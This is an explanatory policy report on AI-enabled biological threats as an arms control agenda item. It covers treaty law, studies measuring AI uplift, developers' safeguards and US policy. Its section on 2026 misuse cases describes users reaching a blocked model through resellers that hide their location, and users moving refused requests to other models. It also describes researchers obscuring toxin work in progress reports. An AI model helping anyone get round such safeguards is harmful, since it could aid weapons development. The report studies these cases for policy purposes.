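# AI-Enabled Biological Threats and Non-State Actors as Items in Arms Control Talks

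## Biological weapons, non-state actors and how items reach an arms control agenda

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms, or poisons made by organisms, that someone intends to use to do harm. Several governments now consider the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make such weapons a threat to national security, and rival powers, especially the United States and China, have looked for some part of the problem that they can discuss with each other. Terrorism is the obvious candidate, because no government wants terrorists to have these weapons. Talks on AI, biological weapons and terrorists could end in a treaty with inspectors, or in one sentence of a communiqué that nobody acts on. Telling those outcomes apart requires some ideas from arms control, most of them much older than AI.

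### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, define biological weapons as living microorganisms, such as viruses, bacteria or fungi, released to cause disease in humans, animals or plants. Toxins from microorganisms also count. Whether an organism is a weapon depends largely on intent, since a vaccine laboratory may hold the same organism for good reasons, and the equipment that grows it may also make medicines. Specialists call knowledge, tools and materials "dual use" when they serve both peaceful and hostile ends. An observer therefore cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme, as Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

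The main law on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. NTI's *BTWC Text* (1972) gives the full text of its fifteen articles.

Under Article I, members may never develop, make, obtain or keep germs or toxins if peaceful work cannot justify the kind or the amount. The same goes for weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The article does not list forbidden germs, so a member may keep a small sample of an organism for vaccine research but not a large stock of it without a peaceful reason. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms designed with the help of AI without needing an update.

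Article III forbids members to transfer any of this "to any recipient whatsoever", which plainly includes a terrorist group. The rest of the sentence is narrower. Members may not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire the weapons, and a sect or a lone individual is none of these. (UNODA summarises the article as a ban on helping "anyone", which is tidier than the text.)

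Article IV extends the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, to private persons. Each member must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its control. In practice, the state passes a criminal law, and its police and courts apply it. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls "prevent" a much more stringent standard than "prohibit". A law is enough to prohibit the weapons, but preventing them also takes inspectors, licences and people who know what is stored in laboratory freezers.

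The convention has no inspectorate to check whether members do this, and its text does not contain the word "verification". A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation of themselves or an ally. UNIDIR recounts that a British draft of 1969 would have sent complaints about the use of biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General instead, but the final text bypassed that office. A proposed verification protocol, which would have set procedures for checking whether members keep the agreement, failed in 2001 when the United States refused to support it, leaving what Fluegel describes as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

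### Who counts as a non-state actor

A non-state actor is a person or group that acts without the authority of any state, such as a terrorist cell, a sect or a lone individual. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines the term as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Council deliberately chose a wider term than "terrorist". It also covers a smuggler who sells a pathogen and a scientist who ships samples abroad without permission. The wording helps in negotiations too, because governments that disagree about who is a terrorist can still agree on a text that does not define the word.

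Resolution 1540 covers much of what Article III of the BWC left open, and it binds all states. The first obligation listed in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* is that states may not provide any form of support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against the private manufacture, possession and transfer of these weapons.

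A group that a government secretly sponsors is hard to classify as a state or non-state actor, and a UNIDIR study lists state-sponsored terrorism and assassination among the apparent aims of past government programmes. According to the same study, about 25 states probably had an offensive biological programme in the past century, but only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have built sophisticated capabilities that could cause mass casualties or extensive economic harm. Talks that deal only with non-state actors therefore leave out states, which ran the largest programmes. That may be sensible if other talks deal with states, but it may also be why the subject is easy to discuss.

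### Limits on oneself and limits on others

Daase and Kuhn distinguish arms control, a term often used for the whole field, from disarmament, non-proliferation and confidence-building. Arms control in the narrow sense limits weapons that the parties themselves hold, usually so that neither side gains by striking first. The New START treaty, for instance, capped American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550 each, for a term ending in February 2026. Disarmament aims to get rid of a weapon altogether, as the BWC does by banning the whole category for every member. Non-proliferation aims to stop others from acquiring a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except five, which promise only to negotiate about giving theirs up. Confidence-building measures reduce suspicion without limiting any weapon, as when BWC members send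 each other reports on how they carry out the treaty.

An agenda item on non-state actors is closest to non-proliferation. Each state would have to control its citizens, companies, laboratories and anyone who crosses its borders, but would give up nothing from its own arsenal. Laws and enforcement cost money and annoy people at home, though this is a different kind of burden from scrapping missiles in view of a rival.

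Rivals have found common ground of this sort before. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, traces the NPT to the Cuban missile crisis, which gave the major powers a shared reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons "but not necessarily to get rid of their own arsenals". Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts and then a joint one. Several other governments called the treaty discriminatory, with some justification, but it seems to have worked fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 states could have them by the 1970s, and nine do today. An agenda item can therefore be useful even if it binds only third parties.

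The comparison breaks down at one point, though. The third parties to the NPT were governments, which could sign and admit inspectors. A terrorist cell signs nothing. Everything depends on what states do at home, and with AI and biology that means what they require of companies and researchers. Four terms describe most of what there is to control:

- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since the front moves, the same model may lose the title within a year.
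- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it.
- A biological design tool is a specialised AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs molecules or genetic sequences.
- Synthesis screening applies to firms that make DNA or RNA to order. They check each order, and the customer who placed it, for danger before they fill it.

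A government can require safeguards from a company that runs a frontier model on its own computers, and can change those requirements quickly. With an open-weight model, it can act on the developer before release but has little left to regulate afterwards. Screening applies later, when someone seeks physical material. An agenda item about non-state actors can also become one about the negotiating states themselves. If two rivals discussed limits on releasing open-weight models in order to keep them from terrorists, each would also be discussing limits on its own leading firms.

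### How an item gets onto the agenda

Most items start in private preparatory talks, where officials find out what the other side will accept before anyone says it in public. By the time an item reaches the public agenda, it has usually lost its most contentious parts. The American draft of Resolution 1540 circulated among the five permanent members of the Security Council for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the draft began mainly as a counter-proliferation initiative, a term for coercive measures such as seizing shipments, and became a more focused code of conduct that the five could accept.

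A leader can also put an item on the agenda very quickly by announcing it in a speech, without the usual preparation. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats. Russia, which rarely praises American proposals, called the idea "brilliant". By early December, however, Fluegel could point to no further action from Washington, and urged the treaty's members to use their next meeting to keep the subject under discussion. An item introduced this way can drop off the agenda again if no official is responsible for pursuing it.

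In formal treaty talks, negotiators put square brackets around words that are on the agenda but that they have not all accepted, and brackets can sit inside other brackets. One working text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which drafted the failed verification protocol, has them around the title of the first article, around its opening paragraph, and around a mention within that paragraph of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the older ban on using such weapons in war. Where a body decides by consensus, one government can keep the brackets in place indefinitely. This applies to the BWC's present working group on strengthening the treaty, which must adopt its report by consensus under the mandate in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). A conference of all the members then decides whether to act on the report.

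### Why a state may want talks without a result

A government that proposes an item often wants an agreement on it, but it may have other reasons. *Words of War*, a book on negotiation in wartime, builds on an older observation by the scholars Fred Iklé and Paul Pillar that talks have "side-effects", meaning consequences unrelated to reaching agreement. Talks take time, and a party may want that time. They also deflect pressure, because a government that is negotiating can tell critics at home and abroad that it is doing something.

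The book's example from arms control is the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks on conventional forces in Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, though it uses the name of another conference. Several NATO governments wanted to cut their forces. The United States feared that it would have to fill the gap, so it proposed negotiating reductions with the Soviet bloc instead, so that nobody would cut anything while the talks went on. The talks made little progress, as both superpowers intended, and lasted 16 years, according to Daase and Kuhn.

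Talks also produce information as a side-effect. In July 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On that view, the meetings are worthwhile even if they never produce a document, and officials in Beijing can presumably reason the same way.

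Fruitless talks were not necessarily insincere. *Words of War* stresses that sincerity describes what the parties intended, and that honest negotiators fail too. Outsiders often cannot tell whether talks were sincere. But parties do have reasons to avoid talks, mainly the fear of looking weak. In the wars that the book covers, the enemies did not negotiate at all on about 83 percent of days. Rivals at peace have less to fear, and an agenda item on terrorists is probably less risky for them than most, since neither side has to admit a fault or ask the other for a concession. Such an item therefore appeals both to a government that wants an agreement and to one that only wants to be seen talking.

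### Five levels of outcome

Motives are hard to read, so it is safer to judge an item by what it produced. There is no standard scale for this, and the one below is a working tool. Each item gets the highest level it reached.

- Level 0, raised and dropped. Someone puts the subject forward, and no government follows it up.
- Level 1, political statement. Governments declare a shared view or intention, with no machinery behind it. An example is the agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions that the US Treasury Secretary announced after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has it.
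- Level 2, standing channel. Officials have a lasting means of contact or a regular exchange of information. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was one (it was a teletype, never a red telephone).
- Level 3, binding duty. States take on a legal obligation, such as the duty to pass laws under Resolution 1540.
- Level 4, duty carried out and checked. States do what they promised, and someone other than themselves confirms it. Under the NPT, international inspectors check the nuclear facilities of members without nuclear weapons.

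Two borderline cases come up often. The first is a promise to set up a channel, which stays at level 1 until the channel works. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported such a promise from the Washington summit of September 2026. The second is a state's own report that it has kept a promise, which does not reach level 4.

The scale measures how firm an outcome is, not how much good it did. A treaty can bind everyone to something trivial. Johnson cites the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of the early 1990s as a case where a less firm outcome achieved a lot. American and Soviet, later Russian, presidents made coordinated declarations, and deep reductions in short-range nuclear weapons followed. The process moved quickly partly because there was no treaty to ratify.

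## What counts as an AI-enabled biological threat, and how strong the evidence is

An AI-enabled biological threat is a deliberate attempt to hurt people with a disease or a toxin, where AI makes the attack easier, more likely to succeed or more harmful. AI must help the attacker more than a search engine or a friend who studied biology would. Specialists call this extra help "uplift". Researchers have focused mostly on measuring uplift and now have some decent numbers. Intent has been harder to establish, even for companies that can read what their users type.

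Uplift also depends on the user's existing skills. Qi Haotian measures it against that baseline in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars. A chatbot's answer may help a student a lot but tell a virologist nothing new. It may also help only the virologist, if the student can't tell whether it is right.

### Three routes from AI to an attack

General models, the kind behind chatbots, are the most familiar route to an AI-enabled biological threat. They can explain published science, help someone plan, and suggest why an experiment failed. They can be dangerous without inventing anything, because an amateur who could do what experts already can would be able to do a lot of harm. The Washington think tank CSIS warned in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that such models could soon greatly lower the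 "informational barriers" to planning and carrying out an attack.

Biological design tools could make the worst possible attack more harmful, even if few people can use them. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can propose new genetic sequences. Its early uses are medical, such as predicting which mutations in a breast cancer gene are harmful. But a trained person might use a later tool of this kind to design an organism more dangerous than any in nature, and a DNA supplier that screens orders against a list of known dangers might not recognise it. CSIS judged such designs to be considerably beyond what systems could do in mid-2025.

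The research group Epoch AI surveyed more than 1,100 biological AI models and found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5 percent, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). The first Evo model was one of the exceptions because its developers had left harmful viral data out of its training, but CSIS reports that users could undo this safeguard after release.

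An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching the literature, writing code and running other software. It might operate a biological design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use one. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, mainly warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that testers miss when they examine each separately. The Forum calls its considerations preliminary, and there is much less public evidence on agents than on chatbots.

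### What falls outside the definition, and two hard cases

The definition would also cover a government's use of AI for a biological attack, though talks about non-state actors would not. A state programme has staff, money and laboratories that a terrorist cell lacks, so evidence about government laboratories is weak support for a claim about terrorists, although the two often appear in the same argument.

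The definition excludes laboratory accidents because they are unintentional, though AI may raise the risk of them if it speeds up work on dangerous viruses in places with poor safety rules. It also excludes false claims about outbreaks. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings essays, lists AI-generated news of a fabricated crisis among the ways non-state actors could misuse AI, and a convincing hoax about a plague could cause people to flee a city. But a hoax involves no pathogen, so screening DNA orders or guarding laboratory freezers would not prevent it.

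A legitimate researcher might ask an AI model how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. The answer may help detect the next pandemic early, and it may also help someone start one. Under the definition, there is no threat because the researcher plans no attack, but the company that runs the model has to judge this from the question alone. Even an honest scientist may be contributing to a weapons programme without knowing it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's purpose.

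The other hard case is a plotter whom AI misleads. Suppose a man tries to infect a crowd and fails because a chatbot gave him bad advice. Police should treat him as a would-be bioterrorist in any case, but whether his plot was AI-enabled depends on what he would have done without the chatbot, which researchers can seldom tell from a chat log. If he would never have started, AI made the attempt easier and the definition covers him. If he would have gone ahead anyway, the bad advice made the attack less likely to succeed, and counting his plot as AI-enabled would inflate the figures.

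### What stopped earlier attackers

Non-state groups tried biological attacks long before chatbots, and their record gives some idea of which obstacles AI could remove.

In September 1984, the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an online analysis of past attacks by rogue actors. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The cult had its own medical laboratory and people who could work in it, so a lack of knowledge or skill did little to hold it back. The harm stayed limited mainly because the leaders wanted to keep local voters at home during a county election, and food poisoning was enough for that.

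Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that wanted to kill on a large scale, made several failed attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the 1990s. CSIS puts the sect's technical staff at fewer than two dozen and its budget in the millions of dollars. The sect completed many of the steps, but the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and it apparently did not know enough to notice. This is probably the best historical argument that a chatbot could help such a group, since a competent adviser might have pointed out the mistake. However, advice would not have given the sect practical skill or a different strain.

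The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A scientific panel later held that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the knowledge, skill and material through his job, and only his desire to carry out the attack was unusual. AI would have added very little to his ability to do it.

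Less famous plotters have mostly tried ricin, a plant toxin. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the plotters' preparations were crude and impure. They could easily find out what ricin is, but making it well depends partly on knowledge and largely on practice.

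Of these obstacles, AI most directly affects knowledge. It may help with hands-on skill, if someone can describe a problem well enough to get useful advice. It does little to help someone obtain materials, unless it helps them deceive a supplier, and it probably can't give a motive to a person without one. CSIS stresses that costs have been falling for decades regardless of AI. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, whereas in 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, partly from DNA ordered commercially. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Canadians were experts who wanted a better vaccine and did not need to produce or deliver a weapon. Still, it shows that materials are a weaker obstacle than they were in Aum Shinrikyo's day, which makes knowledge and skill more important as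 obstacles.

### What written tests have found

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first careful studies of uplift. Small teams planned a fictional biological attack, some using a chatbot and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

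Within about a year, written tests suggested the opposite. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere created the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. According to CSIS, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test. Troubleshooting matters because it is close to what beginners lack, and people normally learn it from colleagues in the lab.

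Developers also ran their own trials. In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It had decided that a score of 80 percent would mean a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee who used the model scored 91 percent, and the average was below 80. The high score deserves attention because an attack needs only one capable attacker, but it may just reflect the employee's own skill.

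All of these are written tests, which SecureBio's Jasper Götting places in the middle of a hierarchy of evidence, in an essay summarised by mattsbiodefense. They are more rigorous than arguments from first principles and cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a proper laboratory study costs millions. Götting concedes that a multiple-choice biology test "measures something", though not obviously whether a person could build a working pathogen. As of June 2026, only one laboratory trial of novices was large enough to count by that standard.

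### What happened in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of them at a research organisation called Active Site, describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

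Each participant worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. To succeed, a participant had to finish the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference on the main measure.

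Other results were more favorable to AI. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80 percent to 63. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

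The trial was too small for what it set out to find. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 and poor evidence that there was no effect at all. (The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that built the models, was one of the funders, without authority over the design.)

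### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

A model that outscores 94 percent of virologists on a test can still be of little use to a novice in a lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language and select the relevant facts. A novice has to notice what is going wrong, describe it to the model, and judge the reply. Hong and colleagues think many novices lacked the background to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next.

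In the DNA task, the models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. The task was harmless, but similar errors could mislead someone planning an attack.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the summer, people who had AI came to think it helped less than they had believed, while people who did not have it became surer that it would have helped them.

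The participants may simply have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and the group had only four hours of training in how to use the models. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, which suggests that more use would not have helped.

It is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and join all the steps together, none of which the participants had to do. But an attacker might also have months instead of weeks, help from friends, and newer models connected to specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Chan writes in the Brookings essays that AI tools can help unsophisticated actors develop biological weapons "at an expert level".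 Nothing in this trial supports so strong a claim for the models of 2025, and there is no comparable public trial of the models of late 2026.

### Why developers turned on stronger safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards before the results of any large laboratory trial were out, mainly because their models' results on internal tests kept getting closer to the thresholds the companies had set. In February 2025 OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the next level of its safety framework, after outside testers had found its answers on some weapons-related topics more accurate and complete than its predecessor's. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out multi-step research by itself, as "highly capable" in biology and described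 the decision as precautionary.

Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, which is a lower standard than proof that it is. The trial by Hong and colleagues included Claude Opus 4 and o3 with their filters off, and novices who had these models did no better on the main measure. That suggests the companies moved early, at least for novices. But a company that waits for a trial that takes a year to run and publish will have released several more models in the meantime.

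Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. The typical example is a person with an undergraduate degree in science. Another threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, where the worry is more about help for experts.

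Anthropic lists several layers of protection: real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, controls on who gets access, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model itself. Security against theft matters because a stolen copy would not include the filters. Open-weight models pose the same problem without any theft.

By 2026 Anthropic had become less confident about what its models could not do. According to the same unofficial summary, it likely counts Claude Mythos Preview, which it has not released to the general public, as past the CB-1 threshold. The model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe in this category "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns what a model can do, while the risk also depends on its safeguards and on how many people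 want to misuse it.

The change is even clearer for skilled users. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology. These restrictions presumably also inconvenience many people working on vaccines.

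### The misuse cases of 2026

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether any attacker is using one. The first substantial public evidence on that came in September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Earlier examples had mostly come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

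The people in all five cases were working scientists, and most had links to a state. One group, whose work was meant for a military research institute, sought help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Claude's filters blocked the request. The group had reached Claude through a reseller that hid its customers' locations, and the reseller later began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

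The remaining cases show the limits of filters. A customer of a different reseller had Claude draft a whole grant application on viruses of the smallpox family in about an hour. The filters didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude in computational work on venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers or to poisons. The filters mostly allowed that work too, as Anthropic had designed them to. One of the two researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. The routes also overlapped in the toxin cases, since a general model was helping to build and run biological design software.

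Anthropic combined technical and contextual evidence to judge intent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary. The technical evidence included whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and how capable the model was. The contextual evidence was the country, the institution's standing, how far the research had progressed, and whether the user was hiding their identity or location. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

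Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the places where these scientists work, so anyone there who uses it, for any purpose, has to hide their location. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Country of origin is also awkward evidence, because using it builds the rivalry between states into the judgement. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling" and described the activity as state-sponsored.

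If that description is right, the five cases point to a different problem from the one rivals find easiest to discuss. None involves a terrorist, and none is an attack or a known attempt at one, so none meets the definition of an AI-enabled biological threat. They do show that resellers can get around one company's controls, and a terrorist could use a reseller too.

Google's case is closer to the definition. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, includes an incident that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a user trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. The user's purpose is much clearer than in any of Anthropic's cases. But turning a guide into a weapon is hard, as the ricin plotters found. Anthropic also thinks open malice is often a sign that a person is not very sophisticated, because a capable attacker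 would disguise the request as ordinary science.

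## How American security bodies came to treat AI and biology as a joint threat

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was probably the first presidential order to treat AI and biological weapons as one problem. Made-to-order DNA had worried people since 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the response by government and industry as "a progression of reactive steps." With AI, by contrast, the government tried to act before anything had gone wrong.

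Since 2023 American officials have named AI-enabled biological threats in reports much more often than they have tested whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon. Naming a threat in a report obliges nobody to do anything. The rules that require a company or laboratory to act, and penalize it if it doesn't, apply mainly to those that buy and sell DNA.

| Document | Named? | Tested for? | Regulated? |
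|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, by developers, who had to report results | In part, through research funding |
| Homeland Security report, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, if developers agreed | No |
| Biotechnology commission, April 2025 | Yes, mainly as a race with China | No | No |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Biology, with little on AI | No | Ordered, and delivered late |
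| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Proposed | Proposed |
| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | AI and biology separately | No | No |
| Frontier model order, June 2026 | Cyber | Cyber, if developers agree | No |
| Synthesis screening policy, November 2026 | Yes | Screening software only | Yes, for federally funded buyers |

### The 2023 order and the duties it created

The 2023 order counted a model as potentially dangerous if it substantially lowered "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The word "non-experts" suggests terrorists and lone individuals, since a state weapons programme can hire experts.

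Developers had the heaviest duty. A company training a very large model had to report it to the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which tend to be smaller. In January 2024 the White House announced that it was compelling these reports under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting that September but never finished it.

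The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how AI might help or hinder CBRN attacks, and published a fact sheet on time in April 2024. The full report, released later, covered AI's uses in both aiding and thwarting such attacks, according to *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, a Nextgov article reposted by Counter-IED Report. The department also warned that existing rules on biological and chemical research had weak spots that AI could make more dangerous. The report's many recommendations were not binding.

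The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had the same 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA orders, and released it on the Monday after the deadline. The purpose given in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was to "encourage" suppliers to screen. Suppliers could ignore it if they were willing to lose customers, because researchers with federal life sciences money had to buy from firms that followed it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department.)

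In October 2024, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI gave the AI Safety Institute, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers cooperated. The institute was to check, among other things, whether the models could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons". It met the requirement months early, publishing results with its British counterpart for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, both of which covered biology. The memorandum also told several agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats, but outsiders can't tell how far they got.

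### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which ended the developers' reporting duty. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, says the administration's early actions on AI mostly removed rules. Biology still came up repeatedly, generally under other headings.

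In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body set up by Congress, treated AI and biology mainly as a matter of competition with China. It predicted "a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and feared that China would get there first. It asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, but its recommendations were not binding.

Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on May 5, 2025, was mainly about risky experiments on pathogens. It gave OSTP 90 days to replace the screening framework and 120 days to replace the policy on dangerous research. OSTP missed both deadlines. It approved the research policy more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

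The research policy addresses AI, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlighted, but its binding provisions on AI are narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous organism that came out of computational work. Purely computational research remains allowed, even if it produces software that could design new organisms, unless a partner such as a "country of concern" takes part. Under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), federally funded research should not take place in such countries at all.

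The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy of July 2025, linked AI and biology more directly. It warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", a phrase that covers both governments and individuals. The plan called for every institution that receives federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The plan was not binding, but the screening policy of November 2026 largely carries out this proposal.

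Testing went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed biosecurity as one example. CAISI is the developers' main contact in government and can test a model when the company agrees, but it cannot require a company to submit a model or stop a release. Its best-known public evaluation, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, was mostly about performance, cost, security and political censorship. Keeping biological results private is sensible because they would show a terrorist which model to use, but it leaves the public with very little evidence to check officials' statements that they test for biological risks.

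The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers the arrangement "too dependent on voluntary restraint". It points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring pre-release reviews, outside audits or incident reports, and that no agency has general authority to stop a deployment.

### What the intelligence agencies wrote

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) discusses AI and biological weapons several pages apart, without connecting them.

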